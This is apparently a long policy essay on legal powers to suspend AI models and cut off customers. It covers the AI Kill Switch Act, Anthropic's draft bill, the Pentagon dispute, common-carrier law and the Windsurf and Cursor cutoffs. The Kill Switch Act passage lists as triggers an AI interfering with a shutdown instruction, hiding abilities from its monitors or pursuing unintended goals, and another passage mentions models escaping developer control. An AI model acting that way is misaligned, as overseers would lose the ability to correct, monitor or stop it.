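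The essay also argues that other legal routes are weak. For example, the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the statute behind those sanctions protects "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. On the published evidence, the Harvard essay has the better argument about ordinary users, but the case for controlling employees' access to the weights is much stronger.

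No court has decided the question. Legion sued in Washington on 23 June, asking the judge to cancel the order and signalling that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so its criticism of the order comes from an advocate. If the government uses the power again and settles within weeks, the next lawsuit could also be dropped before a ruling.

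### Proposals for a standing power

Anthropic and its critics agree that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. They disagree about who should decide, on what evidence, and whether a court should rule before the shutdown or after it. These are the main American options as of early December 2026, alongside the power that the government has already used:

| Power | Who decides | Required finding | Role of the courts | Status |
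|---|---|---|---|---|
| June export letter | Commerce Department | No published threshold | Lawsuits afterwards | Lifted; Commerce may reimpose it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | Appeal afterwards | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | "Imminent catastrophic risk", in writing | No court order needed first | Introduced in July; revision outlined |
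| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk above fixed thresholds | Ruling before any suspension | Circulated privately |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. The bill would require large providers to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off users' access to it and suspend particular accounts. It would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earned at least $500 million in the previous year.

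The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but would first have to determine that a covered incident has occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut down, hiding an ability from its monitors or pursuing a goal that nobody intended. That last category could be very wide, because it includes a model behaving contrary to instructions in a "high-stakes context", which an AI agent in a bank or hospital might do through an ordinary mistake. The bill limits the risk of overreaction by requiring the government's response to be proportionate.

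A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The order would stay in force in the meantime. The company would have 60 days to appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. A system that earns $500 million a year brings in about $1.4 million a day, so a provider at that threshold could not profitably ignore an order.

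The bill makes more provision for dependent users than the June letter did. A provider would have to tell them about an order as far as practicable, and the government would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rules. The government would also consider requiring providers to be able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But only the provider could ask for reconsideration or use the bill's route to the appeals court, so a customer like Legion would have to rely on the provider to object.

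The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the Fable 5 shutdown. A person who tricks a model into finding bugs has not caused any of the listed incidents, and the bill excludes structured testing. A model released in June also had no revenue from the previous year, though the department could change the definitions by rule. The bill might not cover the event that prompted it either. Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. In late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the session ended.

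Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October, would set a higher barrier. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft bars any other department or official from suspending a model.

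Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. The journalist Shakeel Hashim argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) that the draft could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. It would also let the evaluators who check models certify themselves. Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected these evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override some state AI laws, but its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft as a translation of proposals the company had made for months (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, 2026).

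Requiring a judge's approval is easier to defend than the thresholds. A federal judge can issue an emergency order within hours, and if the June shutdown was based on a misunderstanding, having to show evidence would have protected customers from it. But under the thresholds, even if Commerce could prove that a model was about to help someone kill 40 people, the judge would have to leave it running unless the expected injuries or damage were large enough to qualify. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in making its products hard to recall. Still, its draft would let a court act before anyone was hurt, whereas the Kill Switch Act requires an incident first.

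The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the Commerce Department act on its own written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, CFO Dive reported. That would be faster than going to a judge, and would still require officials to write down the reasons that were missing in June. Trahan outlined a revised version on 19 November, but the text had not been published by the end of the month. In the Senate, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and Majority Leader John Thune have been negotiating another bill, but none of these proposals is law.

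### The Pentagon and a supplier that can refuse

A government that depends on a provider may worry more about losing access to a model than about having one shut off. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over the company's refusal to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved. Hegseth wanted AI contracts to permit any lawful use and gave Anthropic until 27 February 2026 to agree.

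Anthropic refused. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage. The label also put Anthropic's business with other companies at risk, because military contractors had to consider whether they could keep using Claude in their own work.

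The government's underlying worry was reasonable. Its lawyers told a court that Anthropic might disable or alter its models during a military operation if the company decided someone had crossed its limits. Soldiers could not safely plan around software that a private company might withdraw halfway through a mission. There is also a democratic argument that elected officials, including Congress, should decide how a country fights, without company executives having a veto.

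Anthropic answered that it could neither switch Claude off nor change it remotely, because the military ran the model inside classified systems that the company could not reach. If that is right, the Pentagon had already removed the most urgent risk by controlling the computers. It would still depend on Anthropic for repairs and newer versions, and the model could still refuse requests. But a customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually buy from someone else, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the deadline.

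Hegseth had also threatened to force Anthropic to serve the military by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government require companies to give its orders priority. This threat treated Claude as essential, which was awkward to combine with a supply-chain label that treated it as too dangerous to keep using.

The first court rulings were split. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's directive and one version of the label. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second version, issued under a different procurement law, while it considered the case. The Pentagon could therefore exclude Claude from covered contracts, but other agencies could keep using it. Rozenshtein, who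 called the label legally dubious, noted in mid-June that Anthropic was still fighting it in court.

The administration has also tried to prevent such disputes through its rules for buying AI. A national-security memorandum quoted by Krikorian states that companies must not be able to switch off or weaken AI that soldiers rely on, or to change it significantly unless the government knows and agrees. In March, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause requiring suppliers to allow any lawful government use. The agreement it approved with OpenAI in April is narrower, but prevents OpenAI from suspending an agency solely for breaking OpenAI's usage policy.

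Krikorian noted the irony that the June order did to civilian customers almost exactly what the memorandum forbids companies to do to the military. A hospital has as much reason as an army to fear suddenly losing access to a model, but it can't write procurement rules to prevent this.

### Exclusion by country or owner

Providers also refuse whole groups of customers even when no government order targets a particular model. In June 2024 OpenAI warned developers in countries it does not serve, including China, that it would block their API traffic from 9 July. Those who had been connecting anyway had about two weeks to find an alternative. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Zhipu quickly offered discounts or free use to developers who switched. Microsoft continued to sell OpenAI's models to eligible business customers in China through its own cloud, so access could depend on which company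 sold it.

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 cuts off companies that are mostly Chinese-owned, even a software firm in Singapore, whatever they use Claude for. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel companies to share data or help the intelligence services, and that some had used foreign subsidiaries to get round its restrictions. An executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Accepting that loss makes the security argument more credible, though the rule also keeps Claude away from companies that build competing models.

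Such rules are easy to apply because the provider doesn't have to find out what anyone did, but for the same reason they cut off payroll companies as well as spies. They are also least effective against the most determined users, such as those who ran the distillation campaigns through resellers. They encourage excluded customers to pay for substitutes that no American company can switch off.

Anthropic's existing checks did not help it comply with the June letter. A network address suggests where a user is, and company records can show who owns a company, but neither shows whether a person typing in Chicago has a Canadian passport. Anthropic could prepare for another order by recording every user's nationality, which might spare Americans from the next shutdown. But it would have to collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, and having those records would make it easier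 to exclude foreigners.

### Europe's response

The June order applied equally to a hospital in Lyon and a military laboratory in Beijing. European governments already had reason to worry about depending on American technology. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. Later that year, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany.

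American companies have tried to reassure European customers. Microsoft, for example, promised in April 2025 to go to court against any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. A court challenge would be useful against a threat that develops slowly. It would have done little for a customer on 12 June, when Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with an order, unless a judge had paused the order before the deadline.

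Some governments are instead changing what they buy. The European Commission published criteria in October 2025 for judging a cloud service's independence, including its exposure to foreign law, and used them in a tender worth up to €180 million. In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use models from Mistral, a Paris company, on infrastructure under French control.

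Keeping data in Europe does not protect a hospital's access to a model if the company running it has to obey US government orders. A European provider offers more protection from those orders, but European authorities can cut off access too, as Italy's did with ChatGPT in 2023. An open-weight model on the hospital's own machines is safer from both, but the hospital has to accept a somewhat weaker model and employ people who can run it. It will probably still need American-designed chips when it replaces those machines.

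## Would common-carrier law oblige AI providers to serve everyone?

A hospital that can't run its own AI model might want a legal right to keep using someone else's. US law has long given railway passengers and telephone subscribers a similar right to service by treating railways and telephone companies as common carriers. The law probably wouldn't treat an AI provider as a common carrier today, and a provider that did become one could still ban people who misuse its models. But courts and regulators have spent centuries deciding when a business that must serve the public may turn someone away, and several of their rules would suit AI.

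### From inns to broadband

Courts in medieval England required innkeepers, ferrymen, millers, blacksmiths and some other tradesmen to serve anyone who could pay. A traveller refused a room at nightfall might have nowhere else to sleep. The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman recounts in *Deplatforming* (2023) that by 1683 a customer could sue a carrier for refusing to transport goods, just as a guest could sue an innkeeper for refusing a bed.

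Congress later put the duty into statutes. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 applied it to railways. According to Bhagwat's *Social Media Platforms as Common Carriers* (2025), courts disagreed about whether telephone companies were common carriers until Congress classed them as such in 1910. The Communications Act of 1934 kept that status and created a new regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

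The duties of a carrier have varied by industry and period, but these are the main ones:

- serve anyone who makes a reasonable request
- treat similar customers alike, unless there is a good reason not to
- charge reasonable prices
- keep a service going until the regulator allows it to stop

The price rule supports the duty to serve. Without a limit on prices, a railway that had to carry a farmer's grain could still turn the farmer away by quoting a thousand dollars a sack.

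Computers made it harder to say which services the duties covered. From the 1960s the FCC had to decide whether they applied to companies that processed data sent over telephone lines. It kept carrier duties for basic transmission but did not impose them on data processing, as Reid (2024) describes in *Uncommon Carriage*. Congress wrote a similar division into law in 1996, when it separated "telecommunications services" from "information services".

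Net neutrality rules bar internet service providers from blocking, slowing or favouring lawful traffic. The long fight over them was largely about whether broadband is a telecommunications service or an information service. The FCC adopted such rules in 2015 by classing broadband as telecommunications, dropped them in 2017 and restored them in 2024. On 2 January 2025 the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that broadband is an information service, which ended the federal rules. California still has its own net neutrality law.

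A model API fits the legal definition of telecommunications even less well than broadband does. The 1996 law defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing without changing its form or content, whereas a model generates new content in response to a prompt. The FCC therefore couldn't easily classify AI providers as common carriers under its present powers. A new statute could impose carrier duties on them, or a court could try to apply the older common law, which judges develop case by case.

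### Which businesses are carriers?

A common-law claim against an AI provider isn't far-fetched. In 2022 an Ohio court let the state pursue a claim that Google's search engine was a common carrier, without having to decide whether the claim was right. Whether such a claim could succeed against an AI provider would depend heavily on the court's test for a common carrier.

The most widely accepted test for a common carrier is whether a business offers its service to the public at large, or "holds itself out" as doing so. AI providers advertise their APIs to everyone and offer the same standard contract to any developer in a supported country. But their usage policies exclude some people, and the federal appeals court in Atlanta treated similar terms as a reason why social networks were not carriers. Sitaraman thinks the court got the history wrong. In 1858 Wisconsin's supreme court allowed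 a gas company with a local monopoly to set reasonable conditions for its customers, but the company still had to serve the public. Under the holding-out test, the public version of Claude looks more like a carrier's service than Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to organisations it had chosen.

Reid points out that the test is circular. If a carrier is defined as a business that serves everyone, a company can avoid the duty to serve everyone by refusing some people. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, objected in 2017 that net neutrality rules on this basis would amount to little more than a ban on false advertising. An AI provider could try to avoid the duty by replacing open sign-up with an application form, but it would lose many small developers, which might make the change too expensive.

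Serving the public can't be enough to make a company a common carrier, because then Walmart would be one, as Bhagwat notes. The federal appeals court in Washington therefore added in the 1970s that customers must choose what the carrier transmits. A model API fails this part of the test because the developer chooses the prompt but the model produces the answer. David Lawrence, policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, drew the same contrast in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, where he called telephone networks "merely passive pipes".

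Another test is market power. Christopher Yoo, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, considers monopoly perhaps the most coherent reason in theory for regulating carriers, but he thinks it doesn't describe well which businesses the law has treated as carriers. Inns in large cities had to serve travellers despite having many rivals, while Standard Oil's dominance of its industry did not make it a common carrier. AI providers also have rivals, but a firm whose agents run on one model may be unable to switch to another overnight, even if it could choose among several within a month.

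Public importance is a weaker test of whether a business is a common carrier. Judges once asked whether a business was "affected with the public interest", but the Supreme Court recognised in 1934 that the phrase doesn't identify any particular kind of business. Grocers are not common carriers, even though people need them more than chatbots. Working in communications isn't enough either, since broadcasters and cable television companies are not common carriers.

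Some scholars see carrier status as part of a bargain in which a business serves the public in return for special privileges from the government. Railways, for example, often received the power to take private land for their tracks. AI providers have large government contracts but no comparable privilege.

A court would therefore have to stretch the common law considerably to treat a model API as a common carrier. A legislature has more freedom because it can impose a particular duty on AI providers without deciding whether they resemble railways. Reid recommends a similar approach. He argues that no single, coherent law of common carriage exists, and that lawmakers should identify the problem each service causes and the rule that would solve it.

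### When a carrier may refuse

Sitaraman examines refusals by inns, railways, telephone companies, utilities and banks, and finds that even businesses that were plainly carriers had neither an absolute duty to serve nor an absolute right to exclude under US law. He calls the usual approach "reasonable deplatforming", and analyses it by asking who excludes, what they exclude, when, why and how. He applies the history to social networks and cloud companies, but the same questions arise when an AI provider bans a user.

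In the early cases, the company usually decided whom to exclude, and a court reviewed the decision if the customer sued. Later, legislatures made some of these decisions. Federal law, for example, requires a telephone company to give a subscriber reasonable notice and then cut off the line when law enforcement reports that someone is using it for illegal gambling. A carrier could also be liable for failing to exclude someone. In 1939 the highest court in Massachusetts held that a jury could find a company negligent for letting a drunk man onto a streetcar, where he pushed a woman and broke her leg. If courts made AI providers pay for harm by users they should have stopped, the providers would probably ban more people on weaker evidence.

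A company can refuse to serve a person at all or refuse only certain conduct. A railway could refuse a drunk passenger but generally had to carry the same passenger once sober. In 1897 a federal court in Kentucky accepted that the Post Office could refuse fraudulent mail, but not that it could, without due process, stop all mail to a man it accused of running an illegal lottery. A court in Utah barred a telephone company from disconnecting a customer's home line over an unpaid bill for a business line. These cases support blocking misuse before banning an account, and banning one employee before cutting off everyone else at the company. Blocking only the misuse won't always work with AI, because a fraudster can split a forbidden job into requests that each look innocent.

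Carriers and innkeepers didn't always have to wait for harm before refusing someone. In 1837 a court held that an innkeeper could turn away a stagecoach driver with a history of fights before another fight started. Two years earlier, Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story had said that a steamboat operator could refuse a known or suspected thief.

How much suspicion justifies refusing a customer has depended on the service. Airlines may remove passengers they think might be dangerous, and the pilot needn't investigate first. But a New York court held in 1945 that a telephone company could not refuse service on "mere suspicion" that the customer would use it illegally. Anthropic's power to act on a suspicion resembles the airline's. But losing an account is more like losing a telephone line than being removed from a flight, because the user doesn't get it back the next day. An airline also has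 to decide before take-off, while a provider can suspend an account briefly and investigate before deciding whether to end it. The airline standard therefore fits a short suspension much better than a permanent ban.

Companies can also prevent harm by setting conditions in advance. In 2021, for example, Mastercard required banks to make sure adult websites checked the age and identity of the people shown, reviewed content and handled complaints. AI providers likewise require some customers to prove their identity or add safeguards to their products. Such conditions let people who can meet them avoid a ban, but they shut out anyone who lacks the right documents.

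The accepted reasons for refusal have changed little. Carriers could refuse people who didn't pay, disrupted the service or endangered others, and they could refuse anyone when they had no room. They could not refuse people merely out of dislike. An 1857 railway treatise listed political and religious affiliations among the unacceptable grounds. In 1880 a Memphis railway defended ejecting a Black woman from the ladies' car by calling her a notorious courtesan. The judge told the jury that a carrier had to accept "good, bad, and indifferent" people if they behaved properly on the journey.

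Public morality has been the most dangerous of the accepted reasons for refusing service. Laws against obscenity and gambling allowed or required carriers to refuse some customers, and Southern states later used their power over the same businesses to impose racial segregation. Sitaraman concludes that rules on exclusion will always reflect a society's values, including its prejudices. Anthropic's clause against conduct that causes it "reputational harms" would be hard to defend as a carrier's rule, because the duty to serve protected unpopular customers, and a customer can embarrass a company just by being unpopular.

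Common carriers usually could not refuse a customer for competing with them, and regulators checked for false excuses. In 1922 a pipeline company said it accepted only large batches of oil because small ones would contaminate the rest. The regulator noticed that the pipeline's owners also controlled its biggest shipper, examined the technical argument and rejected it. An AI regulator would need similar expertise to judge a provider's claim that it dropped a rival because of safety concerns or a chip shortage.

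The best example on procedure is a 1909 case in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a telephone company's decision to cut off a man who kept interrupting other people's calls on a shared line and using indecent language. The company had published rules and warned him first. The court added that companies should not use the power to cut people off arbitrarily, because "some allowance is to be made for the infirmities of human nature."

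Regulation alone would not guarantee AI users a fair appeal, as other regulated industries show. A single flagged incident, such as a bounced cheque, can reportedly keep someone from opening a US bank account for five years, and correcting a mistaken record is very difficult. Travellers on the US federal no-fly list don't always learn why they are on it.

AI providers also decide far more cases than the Iowa telephone company did. Airport security handles its millions of cases with crude rules, such as confiscating a tube of toothpaste that is slightly too large. That's tolerable because the traveller loses little if the rule gets a case wrong. A business about to lose its only account has a much stronger claim to an individual decision.

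### Stopping a service and disconnecting a household

Sitaraman deliberately leaves out what happens when a carrier stops serving a whole area, which is closer to retiring a model than to banning a user. Section 214 of the US Communications Act bars telephone companies from discontinuing, reducing or impairing service to a community until the FCC certifies that this won't harm the public convenience and necessity.

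A carrier that wants to end a service applies to the FCC and notifies its customers, who can object. The FCC then weighs the cost of continuing the service against customers' need for it, and considers the price and quality of the alternatives. This process has usually delayed carriers from ending service rather than permanently stopped them. For many years, an application took effect automatically after 31 days for a carrier without market power, or 60 days for a dominant carrier, unless the FCC intervened.

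OpenAI decided for itself that its newer models were good enough to replace GPT-4o in ChatGPT. Under a version of section 214, it would have had to make that case to a regulator while users argued the opposite. The most likely dispute would be over what counts as discontinuing a service. Section 214 doesn't require approval for a change of equipment that leaves the service as good as before. OpenAI could argue that GPT-5.2 was better equipment for the same service, while a novelist who preferred GPT-4o's dialogue would argue that the service she used had been discontinued.

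Providers retire models so often that a regulator would face a steady stream of applications, most of them about models with close substitutes. Reid notes that when the FCC imposed carrier duties on broadband in 2015, it chose not to apply section 214, which requires such applications, because it considered the rule unnecessary there.

Utility disconnection rules protect individual customers from losing service unfairly. Utilities have long given notice before a shut-off, and in 1978 the Supreme Court held that a city-owned utility also had to give customers a chance to dispute the bill. Sitaraman describes stricter rules in Massachusetts, where utilities cannot cut off home heating between 15 November and 15 March. During the rest of the year, they need the state's approval to disconnect certain households in financial difficulty, such as those with a seriously ill resident or a baby under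 one.

These protections are strong because losing heat in winter can kill someone. Few people would die if they lost access to a model, but the loss would be more dangerous for some users than for others. A clinic might use a model to sort urgent messages from patients, and a distressed person might depend on a chatbot late at night. The Massachusetts rules consider who lives in the home as well as what the utility supplies. An AI rule could likewise consider who uses the model, and protect the clinic's access without giving a marketing agency an equal right to service.

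Most household protections, however, concern unpaid bills. A utility that keeps heating the home of someone who can't pay loses its own money, whereas a provider that keeps serving a fraudster lets the fraudster's victims lose theirs. Utilities law also treats illegal use more severely than non-payment. Los Angeles, for example, has authorised its water and power department to cut off illegal marijuana businesses. The winter rule is therefore a good model for customers who fall behind on payments, but a poor one for those the provider suspects of harming others.

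### The free-speech objection

A statute that imposed carrier duties might still conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make private companies carry speech they reject. Florida and Texas faced this problem when they passed laws in 2021 to stop large social networks from removing certain users and posts. Florida's law protected users such as political candidates, and Texas's law barred the networks from discriminating by viewpoint.

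In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back to the lower courts for procedural reasons. But a majority also said that the First Amendment protects how Facebook and YouTube choose and arrange posts in their main feeds, and that the state could not override those choices to create what it saw as a better balance of opinion. Bhagwat argues that a legislature can't avoid this result by calling the companies common carriers. He compares the case to one from Boston, in which Massachusetts courts treated a private parade as a public accommodation, but the Supreme Court still let its organisers decide which groups could march.

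Eugene Volokh, another law professor, argued in 2021 that states could constitutionally require platforms to host users' posts, though he distinguished this from requiring them to recommend the posts. *Moody* makes that position hard to defend for feeds, but it may still hold for email and direct messages. Bhagwat accepts that the government might be able to regulate these like telephone calls, because the company delivers one user's message to another.

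A model API partly resembles both a social media feed and a telephone call. The provider returns an answer privately to a customer, rather than assembling a public page of other people's opinions. The customer decides whether to publish the answer, usually under their own name. Serving a customer is therefore weak evidence that the provider agrees with them. But the provider has trained the model to answer in certain ways and to refuse certain requests, so it has much more influence over the words than a telephone company has.

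The free-speech objection is much weaker against a law about whom the provider serves than against one about what the model says. If Congress required Anthropic to sell access to a gun shop's stock-control software on the same terms as a shoe shop's, it would hardly affect Anthropic's speech. But Anthropic could fairly complain that the government was choosing its model's words if the law required Claude to write the gun shop's political advertisements. Access and speech are harder to separate when the customer's whole product is political speech, as with a party's campaign chatbot. A provider that refused this work for every party would treat them all alike. One that served only the party it favoured would break the oldest rules of common carriage, though it might have a constitutional right to do so.

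Companies with speech rights can still have some duties to carry other people's speech. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made cable companies carry local television stations, although it had recognised that choosing channels involved editorial judgement. A law that protects competition among AI applications, regardless of the viewpoints in their content, could rely on that case. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett also questioned whether a company that leaves content decisions to an AI tool has itself made an expressive choice. If it hasn't, providers may have a weaker claim to speech rights in a model's answers than a newspaper has in its pages.

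### The neutrality proposals

In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan apply one duty from common-carrier law, equal treatment, to companies that offer foundation models. Their sample statute, in wording adapted from section 202 of the Communications Act, would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" among similarly situated customers. The rule would cover price, access, speed, rate limits, reliability and which versions of a model a customer can use. A provider could still charge more for faster service if it offered that tier on fair terms.

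The statute would also bar providers from favouring companies they have invested in when chips are scarce, charging customers for switching to a rival or for using several models, or using confidential business information from a customer's app to compete with it. Providers would have to publish their prices and their policies on service quality and denial of service. Ramzanali and Rajan would have used the rule to stop Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf in 2025.

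The proposal is meant to leave room for safety. Providers would not have to serve companies controlled by foreign adversaries or those on government sanctions and security lists, and they could obey court orders and other laws. The proposal is also meant to let providers refuse service because of unlawful activity or misuse that creates fraud or security risks, but its sample text doesn't clearly allow this. Under that text, nothing in the section requires a provider to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, this excuses providers from guarding against misuse, when it should allow them to refuse service because of misuse. A court would probably still find it reasonable to ban a fraudster, and a legislator could easily fix the wording.

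Lawful but risky uses are a harder problem. A biologist's questions about a dangerous virus may be legal, as is most sexually explicit writing, but providers restrict both. Under the sample statute, a provider would have to show that these restrictions were reasonable and that it applied them evenly. That seems fair to ask of a company that sells to the public. But if the legislature lets customers sue, a banned reseller could claim discrimination and demand to see how similar accounts were treated, which might expose the provider's detection methods.

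Other parts of the text are surprisingly broad. It sets no minimum company size, so a start-up with one small model would face the same rules as Google. It bans bundling model access with any product the model doesn't need, which might stop Google from selling office software with Gemini built in. But it protects "customers", and a provider's own coding tool may not count as one. The proposal is meant to cover a provider's own uses, so the statute would need clearer wording on this point.

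Ramzanali makes the economic case again with Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC when it adopted the 2015 net neutrality rules. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026), they argue that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell models to start-ups while competing with them. In one group of companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator in 2025, nine in ten had built their business around AI from the beginning, and nearly all of those depended on the three providers. Ramzanali and Wheeler fear that the providers will block or slow these start-ups, as internet companies did with rival calling and video services.

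The history of telephone equipment partly supports this fear. The Bell System, which ran most US telephone service, long barred customers from attaching other companies' devices to its lines. The FCC loosened this restriction in 1968. Lawrence reports that the number of equipment makers nearly doubled between 1967 and 1972, and that the change led to inventions such as the answering machine and the computer modem. He warns that model developers might try to control applications the way Bell controlled equipment.

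But Bell had more than 85% of local telephone service, and its customers couldn't simply choose another network, whereas an AI start-up can switch providers, even if moving takes weeks. Lawrence, who wrote before either neutrality proposal appeared, also observed that several mobile networks survive despite the enormous cost of building each one. He credited competition between networks, rather than facility-sharing rules, with encouraging regular upgrades. If competition among AI models stays strong, a provider that mistreats developers will lose them to its rivals, and a neutrality rule will add legal costs for little benefit. The rule becomes more valuable if one provider gets so far ahead that developers have no practical alternative.

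### Equal treatment and continuity

A duty to treat customers equally would not stop a provider from cutting them all off. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, subscribers lost it on the same day, so none could have complained that OpenAI had favoured another. The sample statute has no rule on notice, appeals or keeping a model in service. The table compares the effects it would have with those of rules based on section 214 and on household utilities.

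| Provider's action | Neutrality rule | Rule based on section 214 | Rule based on household utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops one customer for joining a rival | Forbids it unless the provider can justify the difference | Doesn't apply to a single customer | Customer gets notice and can object |
| Bans a firm for one employee's misuse | Allows it if similar firms get the same treatment | Doesn't apply to a single customer | Firm gets notice and can object |
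| Retires a model for everyone | Allows it | Provider has to apply and wait | Doesn't apply |

The neutrality rule would give customers some protection when a provider retires a model, because it covers which versions they can use. A provider could not withdraw an old model from independent developers while keeping it available to a start-up it had invested in, unless it had a good reason.

The same rule might also discourage a provider from making helpful exceptions. Suppose a hospital needs another year to test a replacement, and the provider is willing to keep the old model running. Other hospitals in the same position could then demand the same terms. If the provider had enough chips to help one hospital but not twenty, the simplest way to comply would be to refuse them all.

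## Can a provider cut off a customer that competes with it?

The neutrality proposals would need a new statute, but antitrust law already applies to AI providers. In rare cases it requires a dominant company to keep supplying a rival. The most likely plaintiffs are companies that make coding tools, because they buy access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI while competing with those providers' own tools, Claude Code and Codex. In 2025 Anthropic cut off most of one toolmaker's access when OpenAI seemed about to buy the company. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it would cut off another toolmaker after Elon Musk's company SpaceX bought it. Neither toolmaker would have had a strong antitrust case.

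### Windsurf and the sale that fell through

In the spring of 2025, Windsurf was a start-up whose code editor let programmers choose among several companies' models. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI planned to buy it for about $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was withdrawing almost all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Blumberg (2025, *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf’s Access to Claude Models*), Windsurf had less than five days' notice.

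Windsurf could still buy some Claude capacity from other companies that host the model, but not enough to meet demand at such short notice. Its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which its present owner, Cognition, still publishes, said that free and trial users could use Claude only with their own API key, which meant opening an account with Anthropic and paying it directly. Paying subscribers kept their access, though Windsurf warned them of possible capacity problems. Windsurf also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter and recommended it as a strong alternative.

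Windsurf had already missed the launch of Claude 4 in May. The rival coding tools Cursor, Devin and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot could offer the new models, The American Bazaar reported.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave two reasons for cutting Windsurf's access to Claude. He thought it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", and Anthropic wanted to keep its scarce computing power for lasting partners (quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025)). He didn't accuse Windsurf of misuse. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay and had recommended Claude to its own users. It feared that Anthropic's conduct would harm many other companies.

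Van Klinken (2025) pointed out in *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* that nobody had confirmed the sale when Anthropic acted. The sale never went through. In July Google hired Mohan, and Cognition, which makes Devin, agreed to buy the rest of the company. On 16 July, two days after Cognition announced the purchase, Windsurf's paying users got direct access to Claude Sonnet 4. Cognition gave no reason for the change, but a chip shortage would be unlikely to end in the same week that Windsurf found a different owner. Anthropic may well have been short of capacity, but it probably chose to cut Windsurf's access rather than another customer's because it expected OpenAI to own the company.

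### Cursor and the deadline that passed

SpaceX took over Musk's AI company, xAI, in February 2026. In June it agreed to buy the maker of Cursor, another popular code editor, for $60 billion, and completed the purchase on 14 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI would keep its existing models in the editor until then but would not add new ones, including its forthcoming Astra.

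OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. It cited two breaches by companies that now belong to SpaceX. Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought the company, and Musk had admitted under oath in 2026 that xAI violated OpenAI's terms by distilling its models. OpenAI added that its responsibility to make sure customers used Astra within its rules grew as models became more capable. OpenAI's contract with Cursor let it cancel only within a limited time after a change of ownership. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed, about eleven weeks.

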